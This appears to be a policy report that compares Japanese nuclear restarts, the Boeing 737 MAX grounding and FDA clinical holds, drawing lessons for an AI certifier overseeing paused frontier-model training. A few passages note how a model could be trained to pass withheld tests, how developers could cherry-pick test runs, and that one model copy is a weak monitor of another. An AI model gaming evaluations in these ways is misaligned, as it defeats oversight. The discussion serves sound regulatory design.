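The Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected a restart application for the first time in November 2024. Its rules forbid important reactor buildings above a fault that could move, and Japan Atomic Power could not rule out that an active fault ran under its Tsuruga 2 reactor. The company had also altered drilling records during the review. It maintained that the fault was inactive and said it would apply again.

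The NRA decided the case on the burden of proof: the company had to rule out movement of the fault, and it failed to. The NRA did not have to show that the fault would move. Geologists can at least date the soil above a fault to see when it last moved, but nobody has a comparably direct test of an AI model's motives, so applying the same rule to AI could keep a pause in force for a very long time.

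Hamaoka's owner, Chubu Electric, came closer to getting the regulator to accept bad evidence. It told the NRA that, to decide how much shaking the plant must withstand, it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's report on an inquiry by outside lawyers, employees actually picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average.

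As a hypothetical example, suppose unbiased calculations give peaks spread evenly from 60 to 100, averaging 80. An engineer who wants a peak of 70 could pick a wave with that peak and 19 others with peaks between 60 and 80. The regulator would then receive 20 genuine calculations averaging about 70, which understate the shaking. An AI developer could select a model's test runs in the same way. A certifier can prevent this by choosing the cases itself or by requiring a log of every run.

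The inquiry found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The NRA discovered the fraud through a whistleblower's tip in February 2025, not by reviewing the application, according to the Associated Press's *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). After officials began interviewing the company that May, employees overwrote some of the selected data to hide what they had done.

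Jiji Press' *浜岡３、４号機の審査申請取り下げ＝データ不正問題、再稼働白紙に* reports that the inquiry found managers who criticised and scolded staff over the slow review may have contributed to the misconduct. Chubu had not responded properly to two internal reports of irregularities. The president and chairman resigned, and in September 2026 Chubu withdrew applications that the NRA had been reviewing for more than ten years. The company intends to apply again.

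### Consent and the courts

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had the longest route to a restart. The NRA cleared two of its reactors in 2017, but in 2021 it banned TEPCO from operating the plant after an employee had used a colleague's pass to enter the control room and intruder detectors had failed. It lifted the ban at the end of 2023. The governor of Niigata, Hideyo Hanazumi, consented to the restart in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him with a vote of confidence the next month.

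Before the decision, TEPCO had pledged 100 billion yen for the local economy, and the national government had agreed to pay for evacuation roads. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* reports that the government also planned to extend financial support from local authorities within 10 kilometres of a plant to those within 30 kilometres. The roads could save lives in an accident, while the 100 billion yen makes the plant more welcome without making it safer.

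In a prefectural survey published a month before Hanazumi consented, 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% worried about TEPCO running the plant, according to Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world’s biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*. Local consent in Japan comes from elected officials, who can give it even when most residents disagree.

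People in neighbouring prefectures have even less say, but they can sue. On 9 March 2016 a court in Otsu, in Shiga prefecture, ordered Kansai Electric to stop two reactors at Takahama, in the prefecture next door. The NRA had approved both, and one was running. The court held that Kansai Electric had not adequately shown that the reactors were safe, and it raised concerns about earthquakes and evacuation. The company shut the running reactor the next day.

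A higher court in Osaka lifted the injunction a year later. It reasoned that once an operator has shown that a reactor meets the NRA's standards, the people suing must show that the standards or the NRA's judgement was unreasonable. The two courts put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under the Osaka approach, courts defer to the NRA's expertise, but residents would have little protection against a fraud like Chubu's because they would rarely have the data needed to expose it. People appealing an AI certifier's decision would have the same problem unless the court could order the developer to hand over its records.

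### What the approval leaves out

In 2014, when the NRA was about to approve the Sendai plant, its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said that it had judged whether the plant met the standards and that he would not call the plant safe. Critics considered this evasive, particularly because ministers cited the NRA's judgement to justify restarts. If the regulator certifies only that a plant meets the standards and the government relies on the regulator, no one has openly accepted the residual risk.

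Tanaka had a decent reason for his caution. Before 2011, officials and utilities had encouraged a belief that a serious accident could not happen, which the Japanese call the safety myth. According to JAIF, the industry's association, the two guiding principles of Tanaka's successor, Toyoshi Fuketa, were to prevent the myth's return and to avoid regulatory capture. A regulator is more honest if it admits that no engineer can promise zero risk, but somebody still has to say that the remaining risk is worth taking. In Japan the governor comes closest to doing so, although a governor speaks for only one prefecture and the benefits and dangers extend well beyond it.

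Evacuation is the clearest gap in the review. About 160,000 people fled the area around Fukushima Daiichi, yet the NRA does not assess whether people near a reactor could get away. Local governments write the evacuation plans, with help from the national government. Defenders of this arrangement say that local officials know the roads and hospitals better than reactor engineers do, which is a reason for local officials to write the plans but not for letting a reactor pass its review without a workable one. The NRA approved the Tokai 2 reactor in 2018, but in 2021 a court in Mito barred it from operating because the evacuation plans for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometres were inadequate.

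An AI certifier could leave a similar gap if it examined a developer's safeguards but not whether hospitals, banks or network operators could cope if the safeguards failed.

### The price of waiting

The delay has been expensive. Japan spent 10.7 trillion yen on imported gas and coal in 2024, about a tenth of its import bill. TEPCO's customers pay at least 10% more than those of Kansai Electric and Kyushu Electric, which have restarted more reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy Aiming to Harness* (2026). Hokkaido Electric plans to cut household bills by 11% if its Tomari plant restarts. These figures overstate the cost of caution alone, because Japan already imported a lot of fuel before 2011 and utilities' bills also differ for other reasons.

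Replacing a single reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, with gas plants adds nearly 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The reactor can produce 1.36 million kilowatts, which at 80% of full output is about 9.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

The regulator caused only part of the delay. TEPCO applied in 2013 and restarted in 2026. The NRA's review took about four of those years. For another three years, TEPCO had passed the design review but still had work to finish and lacked local consent. Its own security failures then delayed the restart by nearly three more years, and it spent the last two mostly on persuading Niigata to agree. Hamaoka and Tsuruga were also delayed because their owners tampered with data.

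The cost of another accident has to be weighed against the cost of waiting. The Independent's *World’s largest nuclear plant restarts for first time since Fukushima meltdown* puts the estimated cost of cleaning up Fukushima Daiichi at 22 trillion yen, or about two years of Japan's spending on imported gas and coal. This comparison suggests that a few years' delay at a plant with real defects can be worth the money, though it does not show whether every review needed to take so long.

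In 2023 parliament moved the 60-year limit on a reactor's operating life from the law run by the NRA, the nuclear regulator, to one run by the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power. It also let owners exclude from the limit any years spent shut down, including for safety reviews, which gives them back some of the lost time. JAIF notes that the NRA will still examine ageing reactors at 30 years and every ten years after that.

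### Whether trust recovered

Support for nuclear power has recovered more than trust in the people who run it. In February 2023 an Asahi newspaper poll found 51% in favour of restarting reactors and 42% against, its first majority in favour since the accident. Fuel prices had jumped the year before, which probably did more to change people's minds than anything the NRA had done. Niigata's 2025 survey suggests that people may accept nuclear power in general but still distrust the company that runs their local plant.

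The Hamaoka fraud then revived public distrust, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). International experts reviewed the NRA in January and February 2026, just after the scandal broke. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna says they observed "a highly independent regulator". Japan is not a neutral judge of a review of its own regulator, but the description is plausible, because the NRA has refused one reactor, barred the country's largest nuclear plant from operating for more than two years and halted the Hamaoka review once it had confirmed the fraud. Its independence let it act on evidence of problems, but at Hamaoka it needed a whistleblower to learn what the applicant had concealed in its data.

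## Returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the design in 2017, grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) calls the grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history. Each country decides whether its own airlines may fly an aircraft, so several regulators judged the same repairs.

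Both crashes began with a false reading from one sensor. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward, and near a stall they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the FAA (2020), if that sensor's reading stayed falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilots.

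After the first crash, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure for pilots and told Boeing to change the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In a December 2018 analysis, which a House committee later published, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still judged the new procedure good enough while Boeing worked on a fix.

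### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. These employees may check a design against the regulations or issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before it enters service. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". But Boeing pays the unit's employees, so they would fail the independence test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

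The FAA has sensible reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official does, and the FAA can keep its own staff for whatever is new or dangerous. But to do that, the FAA has to know which parts are new or dangerous.

In 2019 the FAA asked NASA and nine foreign regulators, including those of China and the European Union, to help examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). They therefore could not properly assess work on that system. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority.

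In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

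When Boeing repaired the 737 MAX, the FAA took back work it had delegated to the company. The agency itself made every finding on the redesigned MCAS, using more than 40 staff and over 60,000 hours of work, and it took over issuing certificates for new MAX aircraft. An AI certifier that normally relied on a developer's safety staff could do the same during a pause if it kept enough experts of its own.

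### How the repair grew

Boeing first focused on changing when MCAS would switch on and reset. An FAA board tried an early version of the software and decided that pilots would need only ground instruction. Later simulator tests exposed a rare computer fault that pilots would have had to counter quickly. Boeing also found that some wires ran too close together to meet FAA rules. If the FAA had cleared the 737 MAX as soon as Boeing fixed the immediate cause of the crashes, the aircraft would have returned to service with both problems.

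The final directive required airlines to make these changes before carrying passengers:

- New software makes MCAS compare two sensors and shut down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so strongly that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column.
- The two flight control computers check each other and stop false commands to the stabiliser.
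- An alert tells pilots when the sensors disagree. Boeing had meant this to be standard, but by mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge.
- Mechanics separate the wires and test both sensors, and the airline then makes a test flight with each aircraft.

The FAA also reconsidered pilot training. In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the revised procedures together at Gatwick, near London. They concluded that pilots needed simulator training, which the FAA's board had not thought necessary for the early software.

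A Technical Advisory Board checked both Boeing's redesign and the FAA's review of it. Some members were FAA specialists who had not worked on the original approval, and others came from NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre. The board could only advise the FAA, which employed some of its members. But it set 11 tasks, such as providing a complete analysis of how combinations of faults could affect MCAS, and the FAA published how it had closed each one. Advisers are much harder to ignore when the public can read their conditions, which it could not do with CAISI's advice on Claude Fable 5.

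Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, flew the aircraft himself that September and signed the order ending the grounding in November. FlightGlobal quotes him as saying he was "100% comfortable" with his family flying on it. Dickson took personal responsibility for the remaining risk, whereas the chairman of Japan's nuclear regulator would not call the Sendai plant safe.

### One failure in a billion hours

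Under FAA rules, no single failure may prevent a safe landing. The manufacturer must also show that any combination of failures that would prevent one is "extremely improbable", which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours.

Flight testing could not show that the 737 MAX's failure rate was low enough. The FAA drew on more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and about 50 hours of its own. By the rule of three, 4,000 hours without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3/4,000, or about one in 1,300 hours. The previous 737 had flown more than 170 million hours, and even that many hours without a failure would only lower the bound to about one in 57 million hours.

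Engineers cover the rest of the distance by calculation. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a sensor gives a falsely steep reading once in 100,000 hours. The original MCAS would go wrong at that rate. If two independent sensors must fail in the same hour, the rate is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or once in ten billion hours. This depends on the failures being independent, and a flock of birds could hit both sensors at once. The FAA therefore also tested what would happen if MCAS did act on two false readings, and found that pilots could still control the aircraft.

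No one can yet do a comparable calculation for a frontier model, which has no separate parts with known failure rates. Two copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistake on the same input, so using one to check the other doesn't provide the protection that a second sensor does. Aviation's failure rates come from decades of service and from accidents whose causes investigators published. Some people have proposed an AI agency modelled on the FAA, but it would start with only a few years of incidents to study, many of which only the developers have examined closely.

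### The families' objections

The FAA published its proposed repairs in August 2020 and replied to about 230 public submissions in its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Relatives of the people who died on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 objected to the design, the assumptions about pilots and the secrecy of the evidence.

They wanted at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. If two sensors disagree, the computer cannot tell which is wrong, but with three it can discard the odd one out and carry on. The FAA replied that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so switching MCAS off is enough. This is a good answer for MCAS, but a false reading can also set off other alarms.

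The families also thought Boeing expected pilots to react to failures unrealistically fast. The FAA agreed that its assumptions about pilots had to be realistic, and said that under the new design pilots would need to use only the control column, with no other urgent action.

The FAA's reply on alarms was less convincing. Victims' families argued that the MAX's warning system could overwhelm a crew and did not meet current rules, because the FAA had allowed an exception on grounds of cost. A union representing many FAA engineers also wanted the cockpit changes to meet those rules. The FAA replied that the older 737 had a good record with a similar system and that the unsafe condition lay in MCAS. Yet the FAA itself listed excessive workload, made worse by false warnings, among the causes of both crashes.

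The families and other commenters also asked for the data behind the decision. The FAA refused because the law forbids it to disclose trade secrets, and because manufacturers might share less if their submissions were published. It considered a technical summary of nearly 100 pages sufficient for informed comment. Another commenter asked to see any objections from FAA employees, and the FAA answered only that the directive represented its considered position.

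The summary let outsiders follow the FAA's reasoning, and many of their comments were highly technical. But they could not check Boeing's figures, and Boeing had already withheld important information from the FAA once. Like Boeing, an AI developer would argue, with some justification, that details of its training methods should stay confidential. A certifier could address this concern by letting experts chosen by the objectors read the confidential evidence under a duty of secrecy.

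The comments led the FAA to adjust two checklists and clarify some wording about test flights, but not to change the design.

### Regulators that stopped taking the FAA's word

Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's findings when they approved American aircraft. In March 2019 China was the first to ground the MAX, and Europe also grounded it before the FAA did. The FAA accepted that each country would make the final decision on the aircraft's return there.

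The European Union Aviation Safety Agency insisted on its own review of the flight controls, which went well beyond MCAS, and on its own test flights. It also wanted adequate pilot training and a proper understanding of both accidents. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

The regulators disagreed about the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty sensor can set it off when the plane isn't stalling. Some foreign regulators suggested that pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA ran 42 simulated tests, in which pilots had to loosen their belts to reach the breaker and one had to leave his seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could also create a hazard that the crew did not notice. The FAA rejected the idea because it considered the noise the lesser danger, but Europe and Canada allowed pilots to pull the breaker.

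Both positions are defensible, and each regulator could apply its own to the airlines it oversees. In December 2022 Congress required Boeing to develop another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings, and required airlines to fit both eventually. The FAA had not considered either one necessary for ending the grounding, so the second opinions and the families' objections seem to have been worth hearing.

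The FAA says that all the regulators reviewed identical data from Boeing. The other regulators could therefore catch a mistake in the FAA's judgement more easily than an omission by Boeing, although Europe's own test flights gave its regulator some protection against omissions.

China's regulator asked for approved design changes, effective pilot training and clear conclusions about the causes of the crashes. It approved the modifications in December 2021, but the aircraft did not resume service there until 2023. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, China had gone nearly a decade without a large order for American airliners before it agreed to buy 200 in 2026. The pandemic had also cut demand for flights, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to trade policy.

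A foreign regulator can restrict an airliner because the plane must land in its territory. It could similarly keep a finished AI model out of its market, but it could not restrict a training run in another country. Second opinions from foreign regulators would therefore do more to guard against an early release than an early return to training. Those regulators would also need the staff to form an opinion and the power to act on it, and Britain's AI Security Institute lacks that power.

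### The door plug and the production cap

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. No one died. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*.

The FAA, rather than Boeing, had issued the certificate for every new MAX since the grounding. Its inspectors presumably passed this plane because missing bolts are hard to see behind a finished panel. Replacing Boeing's certifier with an independent one did not help because the check came too late in the process. An AI certifier who looked only at a developer's final report could miss a fault in training for the same reason.

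The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, which was a new step. A strike and several investigations kept production well below the limit in 2024, and Boeing reached it only in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 on 17 October 2025 after inspecting the production lines. Yamat and Funk (2025), in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, report that Boeing had also followed performance goals it set with the FAA. Before each increase, Boeing and the FAA hold a "capstone review", which according to CAPA covers these goals and whether the factory and its suppliers are ready.

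| Date | What the FAA allowed | Evidence it cited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Repaired aircraft may carry passengers again | Design review, tests and public comments |
| September 2025 | Boeing issues certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks | Review of production quality |
| October 2025 | 42 MAX aircraft a month | Inspections of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 a month | Further inspections |
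| July 2026 | Boeing issues certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft | Eight months of comparing its findings with the FAA's |

Even the step to 47 did not cover the further production line Boeing has opened. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in late November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from that line.

Lifting a stop in steps lets a certifier learn from each step before allowing the next. Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternate weeks was a particularly good idea, because the FAA could compare Boeing's inspections with its own before it trusted them. An AI certifier could alternate with a developer's internal reviewers in the same way. But comparing inspections this way is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. At 42 aircraft a month, Boeing would have certified at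 most about 170 MAX aircraft in eight months of alternate weeks. If one in a thousand left the factory with missing bolts, the chance that none of those 170 had the fault would be 0.999¹⁷⁰, or about 84%.

Approving increases in steps can also make each later step harder to refuse. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, has spoken of raising production by five aircraft about every six months, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. He also told senators that Boeing would not speed up unless production was stable. But once investors and suppliers have planned around such a timetable, an FAA refusal becomes more expensive for everyone, and a certifier who feels that pressure may start to treat the next increase as routine.

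If an AI certifier let training resume with a limited run, the size of each later step would matter a great deal. When Boeing raises production from 38 aircraft a month to 42, the extra aircraft have the same design, so the FAA knows roughly what the small increase adds. But a model trained with several times more computing power may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so good results at one step would be weaker evidence about the next.

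## Clinical holds and advisory committees at the US drug regulator

The regulators who grounded the 737 MAX worked out much of the process for returning it to service as they went along. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely stops and restarts experiments on people, under written rules on who decides, on what grounds and how quickly. It calls such a stop a clinical hold.

### How a hold starts and ends

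Before testing a new drug on people, a company or research institution, known as the sponsor, sends the FDA an application describing the drug and the planned trials. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trials may begin. It objects by issuing a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. During a suspension, doctors may not give the drug to new patients. They should also take existing patients off it, unless the FDA lets those patients continue for their own safety.

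The regulation, 21 CFR 312.42 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, lists the grounds for holding a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people:

- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running it are not qualified;
- the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks;
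- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women with the disease only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

The FDA can stop a later trial on any of these grounds, or because its design clearly cannot meet its objectives. The fourth ground matters most for AI because it lets the FDA stop a trial when the sponsor has not supplied enough information, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

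Under FDA guidance, a complete hold stops all the trials under an application, while a partial hold might stop one trial or only the higher doses.

The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a clinical hold, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. It can give the order by telephone with a brief explanation, but the head of the reviewing division must send written reasons within 30 days. Anthropic received an order in June 2026 that gave no details of the security concern, and the Commerce Department had no comparable duty to supply them later.

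To restart a trial, the sponsor sends a complete response to the problems listed in the hold order. The FDA must answer in writing within 30 calendar days, either lifting the hold or keeping it, and give its reasons. Congress set this deadline, and the FDA added it to the regulation in 1998. If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays on hold, unlike a new trial, which can begin if the agency does not respond. An AI certifier could work under the same rule, which would give developers a prompt answer without ending a pause just because the certifier had a backlog.

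The procedure has two weak points. The FDA may lift a hold when the sponsor corrects the problems or "otherwise satisfies the agency", which gives the agency a lot of discretion. And a sponsor that disagrees with a hold can only ask the FDA to reconsider, starting with the officials who reviewed the trial. The sponsor may suggest that those officials consult outside experts, but they can decline.

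### How often holds happen and how long they last

Holds are hard to count from outside the FDA, because it normally keeps applications confidential and the public learns of most holds from the companies. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, who worked at the FDA, found that its drug centre put on hold about 9% of the new applications it received in the 2013 financial year.

Trials rarely end permanently because of safety concerns. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classifies 28,561 stopped trials and attributes 3.4% of the stops to safety or side effects and 37% to a shortage of participants. Most of the stops were presumably decisions by sponsors rather than FDA holds.

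A hold has no fixed length, because the FDA's 30 days to reply start only when the sponsor submits a complete response. In late October 2025, the FDA put two Intellia Therapeutics trials on hold after a patient developed life-threatening liver injury. The trials were testing a gene-editing treatment for a disease that damages the heart and nerves. The patient later died. The FDA lifted the hold on one trial after about three months and on the other in March 2026.

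Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* suggests that the second trial faced closer scrutiny because it was much larger and its patients were generally older. Intellia agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely in both trials. In the second, it also agreed to give steroids to patients with raised liver enzymes and to exclude people with very weak hearts, according to BioSpace's *Intellia’s CRISPR Gene Therapy Free To Move Forward* (2026). The treatment did not change, but the FDA judged that doctors could now give it safely enough to the remaining patients. An AI certifier might similarly let training resume under tighter monitoring even if no one had repaired the model.

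### Committees that see the results first

In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. This prevents their hopes from affecting the results, but they could also miss a pattern of harm, so an independent data monitoring committee watches for one. The committee usually includes doctors who specialise in the disease and a statistician, none of whom help run the trial or have a financial stake in its outcome.

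A separate statistician prepares the unblinded results, which show how each group is doing. The sponsor's staff may attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee compares the groups. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, normally without revealing the figures. The sponsor decides, and it also appoints and pays the committee's members, so the committee is less protected from the sponsor's influence than the data are from its view.

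The committee needs rules for repeated checks and should agree on them before seeing any results. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee tests for an effect at five evenly spaced points, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14%. Committees deal with this by demanding much stronger evidence at early checks.

Repeatedly patching and retesting a model creates a similar problem. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A certifier should therefore count the failed attempts as well. It could also withhold its test questions and detailed results from the people training the model, who might otherwise train it to pass.

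### Aducanumab

Biogen began two large trials of aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2015. The drug removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen ended both trials after an independent data monitoring committee's analysis indicated that they were unlikely to show the drug worked.

Two months later Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. The FDA and Biogen then formed a working group to re-examine the results and came to treat one of the trials as a success. They had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022).

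On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee of 11 outside experts whether the one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The experts had worked from a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen wrote together. The House investigators found that the document did not adequately reflect disagreement inside the FDA, whose statisticians had doubts about the data. At one point FDA staff drafted a paragraph and asked Biogen to include it in the company's part of the document.

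In April 2021 an internal FDA council also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. The FDA then turned to accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for its effect on a substitute measure, in this case reduced plaque, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It approved the drug on 7 June without asking the advisory committee about this route. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

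The FDA was free to approve aducanumab against its advisory committee's advice, which is not binding. It also had an argument for relying on the drug's effect on amyloid plaque. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial. That result makes it more plausible that clearing amyloid helps patients, but it does not show that aducanumab works, and the FDA did not have it in 2021.

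An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, found nothing inappropriate in the early contacts with Biogen. HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reports that Biogen quoted this finding in its defence. But the same review concluded that the joint briefing document had been a mistake, given how much FDA offices disagreed. The House investigators found the approval "rife with irregularities", as quoted in Fortune's *Alzheimer’s drug approval by FDA ‘rife with irregularities,’ Congress finds* (2022). They also found that the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts with the company.

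The FDA was able to set aside the experts' advice mainly because it changed its grounds for approval after they had given it. A certifier should have to consult its advisers again if it adopts a new reason for approval, and to publish its reply if it overrules them. The advisers should also receive the staff's dissenting views directly, in a document that the developer has not edited.

Other institutions limited the effect of the decision. Several hospitals declined to offer the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021 and soon dismantled most of the drug's sales operation. A training run has no patients or insurers who can refuse it, so they could not limit the effect of a mistaken decision to let one resume.

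### Elevidys and the ten-day reversal

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients receive it once, and doctors cannot remove it afterwards. By June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk.

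A third person, a 51-year-old man, then died in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus to carry its gene. On 18 July the FDA put a hold on Sarepta's trials for his disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, and WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal highly unusual. Elevidys was already on the market, so a clinical hold could not stop its sale. The FDA can suspend the licence of a product that endangers health, but it first asked Sarepta to act voluntarily.

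On 21 July, Sarepta agreed to the FDA's request to suspend US shipments of Elevidys. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company wanted to preserve a good working relationship with the regulator. Because the FDA will also judge Sarepta's future drugs, even the agency's informal requests have considerable force.

That Friday, news emerged that an eight-year-old boy in Brazil had died on 7 June after receiving Elevidys. On Monday 28 July, ten days after its request, the FDA concluded that the therapy had not caused his death and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. BioSpace's *FDA Does 180 on Sarepta, Freeing DMD Gene Therapy for Ambulatory Patients* called the reversal "regulatory whiplash".

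The FDA's explanation was incomplete. The Brazilian boy's death was not one of the three that prompted the original request, so ruling out Elevidys as the cause could not by itself resolve the concern that had stopped shipments. The decision was still defensible, because none of the three patients who died was a Duchenne patient who could walk. But the FDA already knew that on 18 July, so either its request had been too broad or something else changed in the next ten days.

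Pressure may have contributed to the reversal. Families of boys with a fatal disease had a strong reason to object to any delay, and the FDA described patients as "an important voice" in a statement quoted in TipRanks' *FDA recommends hold removal for Sarepta’s Elevidys for ambulatory patients*. Vinay Prasad, the official responsible for gene therapies, left the FDA the day after the reversal and returned in August. This does not prove that pressure decided the matter. Sarepta (2025) credited a rapid and comprehensive review of the safety data, but a published account of that review would have been much better evidence.

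The part of the stop with the clearest evidence behind it lasted. On 14 November the FDA withdrew approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk and approved its most prominent type of warning for the drug. It also required Sarepta to follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year. The company's final report is due in April 2030, according to the approval letter (FDA (2025)). Even if none of the 200 dies of liver failure, the death rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. Sarepta (2026) expects early results in 2027 from a smaller study meant to make treatment safer for patients who cannot walk.

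Ordinary holds are probably better protected from politics, because a division head usually imposes and lifts them. The agency's leaders handled the Elevidys request themselves, and their jobs are less secure. Gardner reported on 1 December 2026 that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (*Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026).

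### Who pays for the FDA

In 1992, after years of complaints about delays, Congress let the FDA start charging drug companies for reviews. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application that includes clinical data, plus annual fees for approved products. The fees pay for reviewers, computer systems and some safety monitoring after approval, and cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs.

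Drug companies help fund the FDA through fees, so the agency may try to please them. A company pays when it applies and does not get its money back if the FDA rejects the application, so the fee does not directly buy approval. The industry has more influence over the terms of review, because every five years the FDA negotiates performance goals with it, including review deadlines, before Congress renews the fees.

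The best-known evidence of harm concerns those deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and they corrected it but stood by the main finding. If they are right, reviewers make worse decisions under time pressure. This is a different problem from favouring whoever pays, and a tax-funded regulator with the same deadlines could have it too.

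The aducanumab case does not settle the question either. In its internal review, the FDA offered another explanation for its close contact with Biogen, saying that it often makes extra efforts for diseases that lack good treatments.

The FDA has some safeguards against industry influence. It can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum, and agency staff face strict limits on owning shares in drug companies. The fees also come from many companies, none of which supplies most of the money. An AI regulator funded by fees would depend on a handful of developers, and a long pause at one of them could cut the regulator's income if the fee rose with training or sales. A fixed levy set by law would avoid that, as Japan's electricity tax does for its nuclear regulator. Deadlines would also do less damage if the pause stayed in place when the regulator missed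 one, as a clinical hold does.

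## Proposals for a federal agency or an industry-funded standards body

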